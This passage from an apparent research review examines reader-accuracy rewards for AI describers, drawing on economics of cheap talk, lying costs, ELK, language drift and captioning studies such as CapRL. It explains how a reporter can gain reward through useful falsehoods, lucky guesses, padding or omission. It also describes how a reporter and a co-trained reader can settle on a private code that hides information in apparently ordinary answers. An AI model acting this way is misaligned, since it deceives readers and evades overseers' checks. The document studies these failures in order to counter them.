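The source and common knowledge together establish the details about the green jacket and Mr Juncker, but a blurred board and a knowledge of cafés give only a probability for the espresso. Human labels may not reflect this difference, because the annotators in both studies looked claims up online, and a search confirms a lucky guess as readily as a sound inference.

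Telling readers Mr Juncker's title hardly harms them. A reader who hears about the espresso gets a right answer with a false account of where it came from, and medical notes show why that matters. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* describes a trial of AI tools that listen to consultations and write them up. Of the staff who answered a survey, 47% reported hallucinations, including weights, blood pressures and smoking habits that nobody had discussed. *Beyond human ears*, a commentary on such tools, warns that notes can record examinations that never took place. An invented blood pressure of 120/80 might be correct, but a doctor who read it would assume someone had measured it, and might not do so themselves. Ferracane and colleagues similarly argue that the setting determines the harm, so inferring diabetes from talk about blood sugar is more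 serious than inferring that two people have a son.

Presenting a guess as an observation also makes readers overconfident. A reader who thinks the reporter observed the espresso might be 95% sure of it when the evidence justifies only 45%. Under the Brier score, this gap adds 0.25 to the average penalty. Saying nothing leaves the reader at 25% and adds only 0.04. The invention therefore improves the report by plain accuracy but makes it worse than silence by the Brier score. Writing "unreadable, but probably espresso" would avoid the harm and keep the full reward for accuracy.

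Comparing several reports helps little if the reporters share the same general knowledge. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that when two models both got a four-option question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with one third by chance. More accurate models agreed on their errors more often. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which come from different companies, had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 on 568 questions.

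*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) converts such correlations into a number of independent sources. If N forecasters' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the group is equivalent to N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent forecasters. Ten copies of one small model had a correlation of 0.70 and were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Different models had a correlation of 0.40 and were equivalent to 2.2. If ten reporters all fill in the blurred board from the same knowledge of cafés instead of reading it, their errors coincide completely, and the formula counts them as one source.

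The distortion is greatest for anyone who uses the reports in bulk. Of 1,000 photographs with unreadable boards, 450 might show boards that list espresso first, 250 tea, 150 wine and 150 lemonade. A reporter that always guesses the most likely drink writes "espresso" 1,000 times. Each report is more likely to be right than a random guess, but someone who counted the drinks across all of them would wrongly conclude that every café lists espresso first.

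## Readers who discount, trust too much or learn a private code

Even when the reporter and reader have no conflict of interest, a false report may be the best way to lead the reader to the right answer if the reader misinterprets reports.

### A false number that helps

Suppose 70% of the café's tables are in use, and the reporter has counted them. The reader expects 50% and moves only halfway from there towards any number in the report, as if the report were no more reliable than the reader's own guess. If the reporter truthfully writes "70", the reader answers 60. Writing "90" leads the reader to the correct answer, 70, so the reporter earns more by writing the false number.

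The false number helps only this reader. Without a report, someone who takes reports literally would have guessed 50 and been 20 points too low. After reading "90", they are 20 points too high. The two errors are the same size for any true figure, because the reporter has to double its distance from 50 to offset the cautious reader's discounting.

A mixed audience doesn't restore the truth either. Suppose half the readers discount and half are literal.

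| Report | Discounting reader's answer | Literal reader's answer | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| "70" | 60 | 70 | 50 |
| "74" | 62 | 74 | 40 |
| "90" | 70 | 90 | 200 |

The best report is "74", which leaves everyone wrong.

Percentages also stop at 100, so the reporter can't raise the discounting reader's answer above 75. Its best option is to write "100" for every café more than three-quarters full, so the reader can't tell those cafés apart.

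A reader who trusts too much creates the opposite problem. Suppose the reporter looks at a grainy photograph and counts 90% of the tables as taken. Such counts tend to run high, so its best estimate is 70%. If it reports the real count, a reader who copies any count it sees will answer 90%. The reporter earns more by writing "I count 70%", which leads the reader to the best estimate but misstates the evidence.

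Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, distinguishes lying, which depends on the accepted meaning of a message, from deception, which depends on how the audience interprets it. If the reporter were a person, writing "90" for the discounting reader would be a lie that deceives nobody. Braghieri (2023), in *Biased Decoding and the Foundations of Communication*, shows that lying and deception coincide when the sender correctly believes that the receiver follows the ordinary meaning of words.

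Braghieri also finds that overreacting to information is more dangerous than underreacting. When there are two possible states and two possible signals, a reader whose belief always ends up between the starting belief and the correct one is never worse off for seeing the signal, whatever the decision. If the reader's belief goes past the correct one, the signal makes the reader worse off in at least one possible decision. For example, the flat "blue" that left a reader 95% sure on 60% evidence scored worse than silence under the logarithmic score.

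### What credulous readers do to a biased reporter

Most of the economics research on this topic concerns readers who believe too much and a reporter who wants to exploit them. In the main example of *Credulity, lies, and costly talk* (Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, 2007), a biased reporter addresses a crowd. Some readers take its figure literally, and the others know its habits and work out the truth. The reporter wants the crowd's average answer to be b above the true figure. In equilibrium, it writes the truth plus b/α, where α is the share of literal readers.

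If a reporter has a bias of 3 points and a quarter of its readers are literal, it writes "82" when it sees 70. The literal readers answer 82 and the others subtract 12 and answer 70, so the average is 73, as the reporter wanted. If only a tenth of the readers are literal, the reporter has to write "100" to get the same average, so each literal reader is misled further when there are fewer of them.

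This assumes a scale with no upper limit. Ottaviani and Squintani (2006), in *Naive audience and communication bias*, add a limit and find that the reporter's inflated reports still reveal low values exactly, but different high values get the same report because there is no room left to inflate them. If every reader takes reports literally, a reporter with a 3-point bias writes the truth plus 3 up to a true value of 97, and "100" for anything higher, so readers are never off by more than 3 points.

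Fully rational readers would do worse. With the same bias, and all values equally likely, the most informative equilibrium in the Crawford and Sobel game has four intervals, and the readers' typical error is about 10 points. In Ottaviani and Squintani's equilibrium, both literal and rational readers do better as the share of literal readers rises. Teaching people to distrust biased advice can therefore leave everyone less informed, and Ottaviani and Squintani favour reducing the adviser's bias instead.

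Chen (2011), in *Perturbed communication games with honest senders and naive receivers*, assumes that some senders are honest and some receivers are naive. The other senders exaggerate, and receivers who understand this become sceptical. Messages bunch together, and a strategic receiver may even respond to a bolder claim with a more moderate action.

The inflation and the case against educating readers both depend on the reporter having a bias. If b is zero, b/α is zero for any share of literal readers, so the reporter writes the plain truth. Even then, literal readers help tie numbers to their ordinary meaning.

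Readers who discount reports give a reporter reason to inflate them even when their interests coincide. Kartik and colleagues also consider readers who lower every figure without working out what the reporter actually does. If such a reader lowers 90 to 70, even an unbiased reporter will write "90" when the true figure is 70. A rational reader who knows this habit recovers the 70, so the inflation misleads only those who take the figure literally.

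A reader's caution can help when the sender is biased. In *Cheap talk with prior-biased inferences*, Lee, Lim and Zhao (2023) study a receiver who stays too close to its starting belief, and find that the two parties together can do better than the standard theory allows. The receiver's caution weakens a message's effect without changing the information in it. When the parties share interests, caution brings no such gain, because full revelation to a reader who believes it is already ideal, and the ceiling at 75 is purely a loss.

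### When a useful message is false

A false message can help a reader more than a true one, even if the reader understands every word correctly. In *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2021) simulated a game in which a speaker helps a listener choose one of three objects. Each object is worth the value of its colour plus the value of its shape. The speaker knows these values and can send one message, true or false, about one of them, such as "green is worth 2".

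In one of their examples, circles are worth 1 and the best object on offer is a circle. Telling the simulated listener that circles are worth 2 makes it more likely to choose that object, because it picks better-looking objects more often but doesn't always pick the best one. If it expects no value from any other colour or shape, it chooses the circle about 91% of the time when told the truth and 99.5% of the time when told the exaggeration. A language model that samples its answers creates a similar incentive, as it did when a flat "blue" earned more than "blue, perhaps red".

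The simulations compared speakers with different aims across all 84 possible sets of three objects. The last column gives the listener's average reward if it also applies what it learned to the other sets.

| Speaker's aim | True messages | Listener picks the best object | Reward on the set at hand | Reward across all sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate beliefs | 100% | 50% | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| The one best choice | 33% | 77% | 1.18 | 0.49 |
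| The highest expected reward | 36% | 74% | 1.28 | 0.52 |

The reader-accuracy reward most resembles the last aim. The false messages sent under that aim more than doubled the listener's reward on the set at hand but slightly lowered it across all sets. The speaker in these runs knew exactly which choice the listener faced, and it became more truthful when Sumers and colleagues had it consider a larger set of possible choices. For a trained reporter, this is a reason to use a broad question set that the reporter can't see while writing. An exaggeration that helps readers answer one known question is likely to make their answers to others worse.

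These simulated speakers had no reason to avoid falsehood for its own sake, but people seem to have one. In *Reconciling Truthfulness and Relevance as Epistemic and Decision-Theoretic Utility*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023) designed a game that separates whether a message is true from whether it helps the listener choose. In the first experiment, participants tried to be both truthful and useful. In the second, where these goals conflicted, participants compromised between them to varying degrees instead of always putting one first. A reward based only on readers' accuracy favors usefulness whether or not the message is true, so any reluctance to write a useful falsehood has to come from the starting model.

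### Frozen readers and readers that learn

A frozen reader ties the reporter's words to their ordinary meaning, but its flaws also stay fixed throughout training, so the reporter has time to adapt to them.

Suppose the question about the tables offers 50, 60, 70 and 80 as options. With the reader that moves halfway, "70" scores 0 and "90" scores 1. Under the earlier formula for ideal training, with β at 20, a model that starts by writing "70" almost every time and "90" once in a million reports ends up writing "90" more than 99% of the time. But a practical algorithm that tries a few dozen reports per photograph would probably never try "90". If the score instead rewards closeness, "72" beats "70" and "74" beats "72", so training can reach "90" in small steps. A graded score therefore gives the reporter more information but also makes the reader's quirks easier to exploit.

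A co-trained reader might seem to solve this, since it can learn to stop discounting. But by the time it does any learning, the reporter may already have adapted. Suppose the reporter now writes "90" for 70 and "60" for 55, always doubling the distance from 50. Moving halfway is then the correct way to read it. The reader gains nothing by changing, and neither does the reporter, at least between 25% and 75%, where the scale leaves enough room. What began as the reader's mistake has become a private code, and both halves of the pair score perfectly with reports that are false in English. (False names in some descriptions of a model's activations carry information in a similar way.)

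If the reader first learns from accurate reports, it comes to take numbers at face value, and the reporter then does best to write the truth. Developers can also check for a code by giving the reports to a reader that took no part in the training. A literal reader would answer 90 instead of 70, and its score would drop sharply. The check misses the code if the new reader is a language model that discounts in the same way as the old one, because it will also answer 70.

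### Language drift

Researchers noticed such changes of meaning well before current methods existed. *Interactive Reinforcement Learning for Object Grounding via Self-Talking* (2017) describes agents that learned to pick out an object in a picture by talking to each other. Training made them much more successful at the task, but their language drifted from ordinary usage. Changing the reward made the dialogue easier to interpret, but drift remained the method's main problem. The paper concludes that such systems need a test of meaning as well as a measure of success.

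*Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (2019) studied the problem in a translation game. One agent translated a sentence into an intermediate language, another translated that text into a third language, and the reward depended only on the final translation. The researchers could therefore compare the intermediate text with what it should have meant. With no other constraint, training produced flatter and more repetitive word choices.

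Rewarding the agents for text to which a language model gave high probability helped somewhat with syntax, but it didn't keep the words tied to their meanings, and the agents overused common grammatical words. Adding a training term that tied the text to pictures preserved both syntax and meaning best, and the agents also communicated best with it.

Like the language-model reward, the KL penalty in current training discourages gibberish but may not prevent false reports, because "90% of the tables are taken" is as fluent as "70% of the tables are taken". The agents in these experiments were far weaker than current models, and a large model may keep using words in their usual sense for longer. That would slow the drift but give the pair no incentive to return to the truth.

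A private code is also more valuable to a reporter and reader when the length limit is tight or the source is hard to put into words. If the reporter has plenty of room to write "the umbrella is blue", conveying the same thing in code earns no more.

### Rewarding usefulness to another AI

Activations are such a source, and a proposal for describing them ran into this problem in theory. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) considers a hypothetical model trained to predict what cameras and other sensors will show. Planners use the predictions to choose actions whose results look good. Some actions would tamper with the cameras, and the predictor might represent the tampering internally even though the footage looked fine. The goal is to train a reporter that reads the predictor's internal state and truthfully answers questions about it.

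One kind of reporter would answer questions by translating what the predictor represents. Another would report what a person watching the footage would believe. If a thief stole a diamond and faked the video, the first would report the theft and the second would report that the diamond was safe. When the cameras work, both give the same answers, so rewarding correct answers to questions that people can check doesn't distinguish them.

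The Alignment Research Center, where Christiano and colleagues worked, offered prizes for solutions and received 197 proposals. Its *ELK prize results* describe a popular one under the heading "train a reporter that is useful for another AI". A second model performs a task using the reporter's answers, and the reporter is rewarded if the answers help. In the most common version, the task is to guess the predictor's activations. The hope was that a true translation would be the most useful answer the reporter could give, especially to a second model with limited computing power.

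The objection is that the two models could settle on a code. The reporter could hide information in its phrasing, or in its answers to questions where people don't know the truth. Such a code can even convey more information than honest answers. If the true answer to a yes-or-no question is "yes" nine times in ten, an honest answer conveys about 0.47 bits on average. A reporter free to choose "yes" or "no" as a signal can convey a full bit, once the second model learns what the signal stands for.

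Some proposals tried to block this by stripping out variations in wording, allowing only a few possible answers, or requiring the answers to be consistent with one another. The Alignment Research Center replied that a reporter could still use its choice among whole stories that fit the footage as a code. Its simplest example is a question about what is happening on the dark side of the moon, which no other answer depends on. Designers could exclude irrelevant questions like that one, but the footage also leaves open whether someone has tampered with the camera, which is what people want to know. The Center wasn't sure that a model could compute such a code efficiently. It treated the possibility as an extra pessimistic assumption and gave prizes to proposals that failed only on this point.

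A reporter has the same freedom with the café's blurred menu board. By choosing among espresso, tea, wine and lemonade, it can send two bits about something else while appearing to make an ordinary guess. The code works only if the reader can learn it, so the objection applies mainly to readers trained with the reporter. A frozen reader would take "espresso" as a claim about the menu.

When a reporter lacks the facts, checking its answers against the truth doesn't establish whether it is honest. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives two conditions that together make honesty and truthfulness coincide. The agent must have enough information to guess the fact correctly, and its model of the world's causal structure must be accurate enough to use that information. A reporter looking at the blurred board doesn't meet the first condition, so its answer may be true only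 by luck.

Replacing the second AI with a person removes the most obvious route to a private code, since people won't learn an elaborate one by accident. But the Alignment Research Center found a different fault in that version when the reward depends on how well the person predicts future footage. A reporter that simulates human beliefs already uses that footage to work out what the person would conclude. Its answers therefore describe a world that works as the person expects, which helps the person predict well. If the video is faked, someone told that the diamond is safe will correctly predict that the footage will keep showing a diamond, while someone told the truth might wrongly expect it to show an empty pedestal.

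## Lying costs and checks on single claims

A reporter paid for a reader's accuracy may still include useful falsehoods and lucky guesses in a report. Developers can address both directly by checking some statements against the source and penalizing the reporter for those that fail. Economists call such penalties lying costs, and have mostly studied how they affect a sender who wants to make a good impression.

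### A café owner who pays for exaggerating

Kartik (2009), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, models a case between cheap talk, where the sender can lie without penalty, and disclosure games, where the sender cannot lie at all. The sender bears a cost that rises at an increasing rate as the claim moves further from the truth. This cost might come from random audits, the effort of falsifying records or a dislike of lying.

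Suppose a café owner wants customers to overestimate the share of tables in use by 0.12, and loses the square of the distance between their estimate and that ideal. The owner also loses the square of the distance between the written figure and the true one. In the kind of equilibrium that Kartik studies, an owner with half the tables in use writes about 0.62. Customers know that owners inflate, so they read this as 0.50. The inflated figure misleads nobody, but the owner still loses about 0.014 for misreporting.

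Writing "0.50" would be worse for the owner, because customers would take it for the inflated figure of a café at 0.38. The owner would save the 0.014 but lose about 0.04 more from being underestimated. Inflated language can therefore persist even though it is costly and everyone sees through it. (The language models that Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested also tended to write the number plus the bias, though nobody charged them for lying.)

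Figures can't go above 1, so every owner whose café is more than about 0.83 full writes "1", and customers assume 0.92 for all of them. Even so, the customers' average squared error is about 0.0004, compared with 0.035 in the most informative equilibrium without a lying cost. Quadrupling the cost cuts the inflation to 0.03, and only the fullest 5% of cafés then send the same message. As the cost shrinks towards zero, nearly everyone makes the same extreme claims and the game becomes cheap talk again.

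In an extension, the owner can also stay silent or give a range, which carries no lying cost if the range contains the truth. Customers then assume the lowest value in the range, much as Grossman's apple buyers did.

The owner inflates the report only to get a higher estimate. Without a conflict of interest, Kartik expects truthful reports that reveal everything. A reporter paid for its reader's accuracy has no reason to talk up the café, so a lying cost has no inflation to restrain.

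A charge for misstatement can still change what the reporter writes if the reader misinterprets reports. A reader who moves only halfway from 50% towards any reported figure needs to see "90" to arrive at the true 70. If the reporter also pays the square of its misstatement, its best figure is "74", and the reader answers 62. The charge brings the written figure closer to the truth but leaves the reader 8 points away from it.

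### When the language is imperfect

*Truth and Deception* (Bertomeu and Cheynel, 2026) models the tension between true words and accurate beliefs. The sender incurs a lying cost for departing from what the language prescribes and a separate deception cost when the receiver's estimate differs from the sender's own. The language is imperfect, so the literally correct message contains some noise.

Suppose a house rule counts a table as "in use" if anything is on it, including a forgotten coat. The owner knows which tables have customers and which have only coats, but the correct count under the rule includes both. The table below shows the model's equilibrium for three lying costs, assuming that the owner knows the true state exactly, that the noise varies as much as the state does, and that the deception cost is 1.

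| Lying cost | Average exaggeration | Share of the noise passed on | Reader's remaining uncertainty (1 = no report) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.1 | 11% | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 72% | 0.28 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 97% | 0.48 |

Stricter enforcement nearly eliminates the exaggeration, but it also forces the owner to count the coats. A reader who expects a constant exaggeration can subtract it. Nobody can subtract coats they don't know about, so the reader learns less as the lying cost rises. (Bertomeu and Cheynel consider only reports that are a linear function of what the sender knows.)

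The exaggeration, unlike the noise, depends on the sender gaining from higher beliefs. Removing that gain from the model's equations sets the exaggeration to zero at every lying cost and leaves the last two columns unchanged. The result therefore matters for a reporter paid by its reader's accuracy, because that payment works like a deception cost and a claim check works like a lying cost. If the checker's standard poorly matches what readers need to know, enforcing it more strictly makes reports less useful.

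Bertomeu and Cheynel also consider a charge that grows when a statement is both untrue and misleading. Alone, this charge leads the sender to pass on exactly half the noise, however large the charge is. Combined with a large deception cost, it can bring nearly full information at little cost to the sender. A trained reporter could still avoid this charge by inventing a detail like the chalk cat, which changes none of the reader's answers.

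### How much checking deters a guess

Inventing the claim about espresso raises the reporter's expected reward by 0.02, even without a conflict of interest. But the claim is false for 55% of such cafés, so a check can find it false.

Suppose a checker examines the claim with probability a and, if it is false, charges the reporter 1, as much as a perfect report earns. The expected charge is 0.55a, so the guess stops paying when 0.55a exceeds 0.02, or when a is above about 3.6%. If the checker charges for any unsupported claim, even a true one, the expected charge is a, and a need only exceed 2%.

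The gap between the two kinds of check widens as the guesses improve. The next table is for the same case as before, in which one question in ten is about the board and the reader would be right 25% of the time without help.

| Chance that the guess is right | Gain from stating it | Checking rate needed if only false claims cost 1 | Checking rate needed if all unsupported claims cost 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
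| 45% | 0.020 | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| 70% | 0.045 | 15% | 4.5% |
| 90% | 0.065 | 65% | 6.5% |
| 95% | 0.070 | No rate is enough | 7.0% |

A check for truth does worst against the best guesses, because it rarely catches them and they earn the most.

At these break-even rates, a model that starts out inventing the espresso in 10% of its reports would keep inventing it just as often. Under the earlier formula for ideal training, with β at 20, reducing that to 1% requires an expected penalty about 0.12 larger than the gain from inventing it. To reach that penalty, developers would have to check about 14% of such claims for support, or about 25% for truth.

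### True or supported

A support check tests whether the blurred copy that the reporter received supports the claim, so it rejects a lucky guess that a truth check would accept. A truth check requires the full-size photograph, but developers can run a support check with only the blurred copy, even if nobody knows what is on the board.

The reader's score is the same for "espresso" and "probably espresso". Checking for support also breaks this tie, because it penalizes the flat claim and can leave the hedged claim's 0.02 intact if the checker accepts guesses labelled as guesses.

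Some checkers may reject invented details that the source documents don't mention. The judge in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* is instructed to ignore world knowledge and to mark a sentence unsupported unless it finds a clear passage in the document to back it. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) uses a looser test, in which a verifier looks for contradictions between an answer and a set of retrieved documents, so an invented detail that none of the documents mentions would pass.

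### Two directions for measuring grounding

Such checks usually need a judge to split a report into claims and rule on each one. Jeong and colleagues, whose MaxIM system trains running summaries, get a similar signal from the probabilities a language model assigns to text. They argue the direction of the question matters.

One could score a report by how well the source can be reconstructed from it. "Twelve of the fourteen tables have customers" makes the café photograph easier to reconstruct. Adding the invented sentence "the board lists cappuccino" need not make it harder, so the invention can go unpunished. MaxIM instead measures how much more likely the report's words are given the source than without it.

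Suppose a model assigns the sentence about the tables 100 times as much probability with the photograph as without it, and the sentence about cappuccino the same probability either way. The natural logarithms of those ratios are 4.6 and 0. MaxIM averages over the length of the text, so if the sentences are equally long, adding the cappuccino sentence cuts the score from 4.6 to 2.3. If the photograph makes the cappuccino sentence less likely, that sentence scores below zero and the average falls further.

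The argument depends on how the scores are estimated as well as on their direction. If the probabilities were exact, the forward and backward ratios would be equal by Bayes' theorem. The backward score fails in practice because a model can reconstruct the source without using the invented sentence. A sentence that contributes zero lowers the forward score only because that score is an average rather than a sum.

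The forward score measures support imperfectly. If small white cups on the tables make cappuccino three times as likely, the invented sentence scores 1.1, although the reporter hasn't read the board. "The café has chairs" scores close to zero despite being true and visible, because a model already assigns a high probability to chairs in a café. The score also rises when the wording is unlikely without the source. Jeong and colleagues say this is why a model trained without a task reward drifts towards telegraphic text.

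### Errors by the checker

The deterrence calculation assumed a checker that never misses. If it catches only 60% of false claims, the 3.6% rises to about 6%.

Training can also make the remaining errors harder to catch. In *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?*, Pang, Ye and colleagues (2026) asked ten people to judge false statements about images, 100 from each version of a model. The participants, who didn't know which version wrote each statement, caught 70% of the original model's errors but 60% of those it made after training that rewarded only correct answers. That training had removed more of the obvious errors than of the elusive ones, such as calling a boat "wooden" when the picture hardly shows what it is made of.

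Pang and colleagues then penalized the model more heavily for errors on questions that people found hard to check. Detection rose to 77.2%, and the model also made fewer hard-to-detect errors. This fits the deterrence calculation, in which a larger penalty makes up for a lower chance of being caught. But the method requires knowing in advance which claims are hard to check, and the researchers had to collect five people's judgments on each item to determine this.

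False alarms penalize true statements. The nut warning in the café window is worth only 0.0075 to the reporter. If developers check 14% of claims, as they might to deter the espresso claim, and the checker wrongly rejects more than about 5% of true statements, the warning loses the reporter more than it earns. The remark about the twelve full tables, worth 0.375, would still be worth making under almost any checker.

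Noise can also make training unstable. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* reports this for a graded score of factual accuracy, which varied with an answer's style and the verifier's mistakes. A simpler reward, which an answer lost if the verifier found any contradiction, worked better. The choice of judge matters too. In preliminary experiments for *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, using Gemini-Flash as the judge gave worse results than using GPT-OSS-120B, which was stricter.

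### Saying less, or padding

Penalising only errors encourages reporters to say less, as paying for truth does. This pressure is especially strong when the reward depends on every claim passing. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of passing, an answer with six claims passes 74% of the time and one with fourteen passes 49% of the time.

*Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* used such a reward, with a small penalty for thin answers. When a 7-billion-parameter model answered questions about a supplied document, the share of its claims that the document supported rose from 85.2% to 95.4%, while the number of claims per answer fell from 14.2 to 6.2. Unsupported claims thus fell from about 2.1 to 0.3 per answer, but supported ones also fell, from about 12.1 to 5.9. Rewarding the model for making more claims lengthened its answers and lowered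 their accuracy.

Penalizing the share of claims that are false, instead of their number, encourages reporters to pad their answers with true but trivial claims. If an answer has five claims and one is false, adding fifteen such claims lowers the error rate from 20% to 5% without removing the false one. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), on training a medical model, describes this evasion and counters it by grouping claims with similar meanings and weighting each group by its estimated contribution to the answer.

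Another approach is to penalise omissions as well. *KuaFu* (2026) describes a model that answers questions about long records of users' behaviour from a compressed version of each record. Its reward penalised fabrication, omission and two other kinds of error. Fabrication fell from 33.5% to 4.5% on 1,000 test questions. Completeness stayed close to its earlier level, at 91.5%, though missed or incomplete answers rose slightly. The judge compared the answers with the full record, so a lucky guess about something lost in compression could still pass.

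A reward for reader accuracy already penalizes some omissions, so it complements a claim check. The reward gives the reporter a reason to mention the full tables, and the check gives it a reason not to make false claims about the menu board. Neither gives it a reason to include a true fact that no question covers, because including it earns the reporter nothing and the check might wrongly flag it.

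### Sources that nobody can check

If a clinic deletes the recording of a consultation after an AI tool has written it up, nobody can compare the note with what the doctor and patient said. Developers can still check the tool's claims during training, using recordings they have kept, and hope that it keeps reporting accurately when its notes can't be checked.

Claims about a model's internal activations are harder to check, because people can't read activations directly even when they have access to them. A fact-checking reward therefore has to rely on checking the claims against something else, such as the text the model was processing. A description can then pass by being right about the text, even if the activations didn't contain that information.

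## Image and chart describers trained on a reader's answers

Descriptions of pictures and charts are easier to check than descriptions of activations, because anyone can compare them with the original. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups trained describers with a reader-accuracy reward or an alternative to it, then measured the describers' omissions and errors.

### How CapRL trains a describer

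CapRL uses two small models. The describer starts as Qwen2.5-VL-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters that accepts pictures and text. The reader, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, is about the same size but accepts only text. Xing and colleagues gathered photographs, charts and documents, and had a much larger model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, write multiple-choice questions about them.

They then had another copy of Qwen2.5-VL-3B answer each question once with the picture and once without it, and kept only the questions it got right with the picture and wrong without it. About 75,000 pictures still had questions after this step.

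The filter affects which invented details can earn a reward. The filtering model is the same as the untrained describer, so it couldn't read the café's blurred menu board either, and most questions about the board would be dropped. A question about the first drink listed would remain if the model guessed correctly from the cups on the tables but wrongly without the picture. The filter therefore removes most questions about details the describer can't see, but keeps some that it can answer by guessing from context.

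Training then follows the four steps described earlier, with several captions per picture and a KL penalty. The program shuffles the answer options each time, because the reader picks options in some positions more often than others. The trained describer averaged 47.3 on five tests when each caption's reward depended on one answer, and 48.4 when the reward depended on four.

### What the reader gained

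To evaluate the describer, Xing and colleagues had a fixed text-only reader answer questions from 11 public tests using only the captions. The reader averaged 39.9% accuracy with the untrained describer's captions and 48.3% with the trained one's, the same as with captions from Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a model 24 times as large. The gains were largest on images with a lot to read. Accuracy rose from 40.2% to 64.8% on infographics and from 65.6% to 80.5% on one set of charts, but only from 22.6% to 23.4% on MathVision, a set of mathematics problems with pictures.

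In a smaller experiment with 20,000 pictures, using one question per picture raised the average score on five tests from 40.6 to 48.0, nearly as much as using three, which raised it to 48.5. The describer never sees the questions, so it has to learn which kinds of detail people ask about across all the pictures. Using fewer questions per picture makes the reward noisier but doesn't change the average reward for a given kind of detail, whether true or invented.

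The captions were also useful for training other models. A new image model trained on a million CapRL captions averaged 59.7 on 12 tests, while one trained on a million captions from an existing dataset, DenseFusion, averaged 57.1. A model trained on CapRL's captions of DenseFusion's pictures averaged 59.9, so the advantage came from the captions rather than the pictures. None of these scores measures the number of false sentences in the captions.

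### What happened to correctness

Tang and colleagues measured correctness separately, using a model to list each caption's basic claims and a model judge to score each claim against the picture. CapRL's training raised the reader's average accuracy on one set of nine tests from 45.77 to 51.07, with gains on every test. Average correctness on a different set of nine fell from 67.77 to 66.91. It fell on seven of those tests, by as much as 3.16 points, and rose on the other two. Only four tests appear in both sets, and on three of them reader accuracy rose while correctness fell.

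These correctness scores depend on the judge. Even Qwen3-VL-32B, a much larger describer, scored only 69.87, so the judge may be rejecting some true claims. The difference between two describers' scores is probably more informative than either score alone, though a difference of less than a point is weak evidence.

Correctness is also a share of claims, so a small drop in it can accompany a larger rise in the number of false claims. If the untrained describer made 20 claims per caption and the trained one made 30, these scores would correspond to about 6.4 and 9.9 false claims. Overall preference ratings wouldn't reveal the problem. When a judge compared whole captions with those of three other models, CapRL's describer did much better than its starting model (17.56 against −6.89).

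In a training run that Tang and colleagues plot, correctness drops markedly in the later stages while the reward keeps rising. They suggest the captions become more useful for answering the questions but also contain invented details that the questions don't cover. This fits the earlier prediction that untested inventions, such as the chalk drawing of a cat, can become more common as descriptions become more detailed, even though the inventions earn no reward.

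Informed guesses, like the one about espresso, could produce the same curves. Average correctness can't distinguish between the two explanations, so researchers would need to check whether the false claims concern things the questions asked about. If most do, guessing for reward is the more likely cause.

### Paying for coverage, correctness or both

Tang and colleagues also trained Qwen3-VL-2B with a reward for completeness (the reader's accuracy), a reward for correctness, or both. They report the results on ChartQA, a set of questions about charts, and OCRBench, a test of reading text in pictures.

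| Reward | ChartQA: reader accuracy | ChartQA: correctness | OCRBench: reader accuracy | OCRBench: correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 71.00 | 64.53 | 50.16 | 82.32 |
| Completeness only | 74.56 | 65.84 | 47.90 | 81.93 |
| Correctness only | 71.60 | 68.11 | 40.45 | 83.55 |
| Both | 75.12 | 66.72 | 55.34 | 83.09 |

On OCRBench, rewarding correctness alone cut the reader's accuracy by almost ten points, as we would expect if the describer left out text that it might misread. Rewarding completeness alone lowered correctness by only 0.39 points, which could be noise. It also lowered reader accuracy, which it was meant to raise, perhaps because the training questions differed from those in OCRBench.

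Rewarding completeness alone raised correctness on ChartQA by 1.31 points, and CapRL's describer gained 2.13 points. A likely reason is that people mostly ask about a chart's values, and the height of a particular bar is hard to guess from general knowledge. In terms of the earlier formula q × (s − r), an invented value is likely to be asked about and unlikely to be right. The reader-accuracy reward may therefore discourage fabrication in charts more than in photographs.

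The combined reward improved all four scores. Because hallucinations were sparse, Tang and colleagues gave correctness 95% of the weight and completeness 5%. The 5% was enough to prevent the loss of coverage on OCRBench.

### A describer that knows the question

Rewarding descriptions for a reader's accuracy has also reduced hallucination. In *Ground What You See*, Pan, Gan and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model that first describes the relevant parts of a picture or video, then reasons and answers a question. They rewarded the description if a separate language model could answer the question from it alone.

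Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered the model's score on VideoHallucer, a test of hallucination about videos, from 46.5 to 42.3. The full method raised it to 50.8. Without the reward for descriptions, the method reached 48.6. On POPE, a similar test for images, the reward for descriptions raised the score from 86.6 to 88.7.

These tests grade the model's final answers, so they don't show how many claims in the descriptions are true. Unlike CapRL's describer, the model is given the question before it writes, so it can keep to what the question needs and leave little room for untested details. But it could also write its guess at the answer into the description and get the same reward as for a real observation.

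### Judges of whole captions and counts of errors

Xing and colleagues also tested an alternative in which a model judged each caption as a whole. One judge, trained on short captions, scored them higher, so the describer's captions shrank until they consisted only of ":description". Another judge scored long captions higher, and the describer produced long passages unrelated to the picture. The resulting describers averaged 38.4 and 42.5 on the 11 tests, compared with CapRL's 48.3.

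*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) reports a similar failure with a much stronger judge, Gemini-3-Pro-Preview, which scored captions from 0 to 10. Hallucinations fell quickly, but captions became much shorter and left out more facts, especially when the judge had no reference caption. Without a reference caption, the describer's score for reporting the number of objects fell from 44.1 to 31.1 on a public captioning test. The judge was instructed to penalize hallucination more than omission, so saying less was an easy way to score well.

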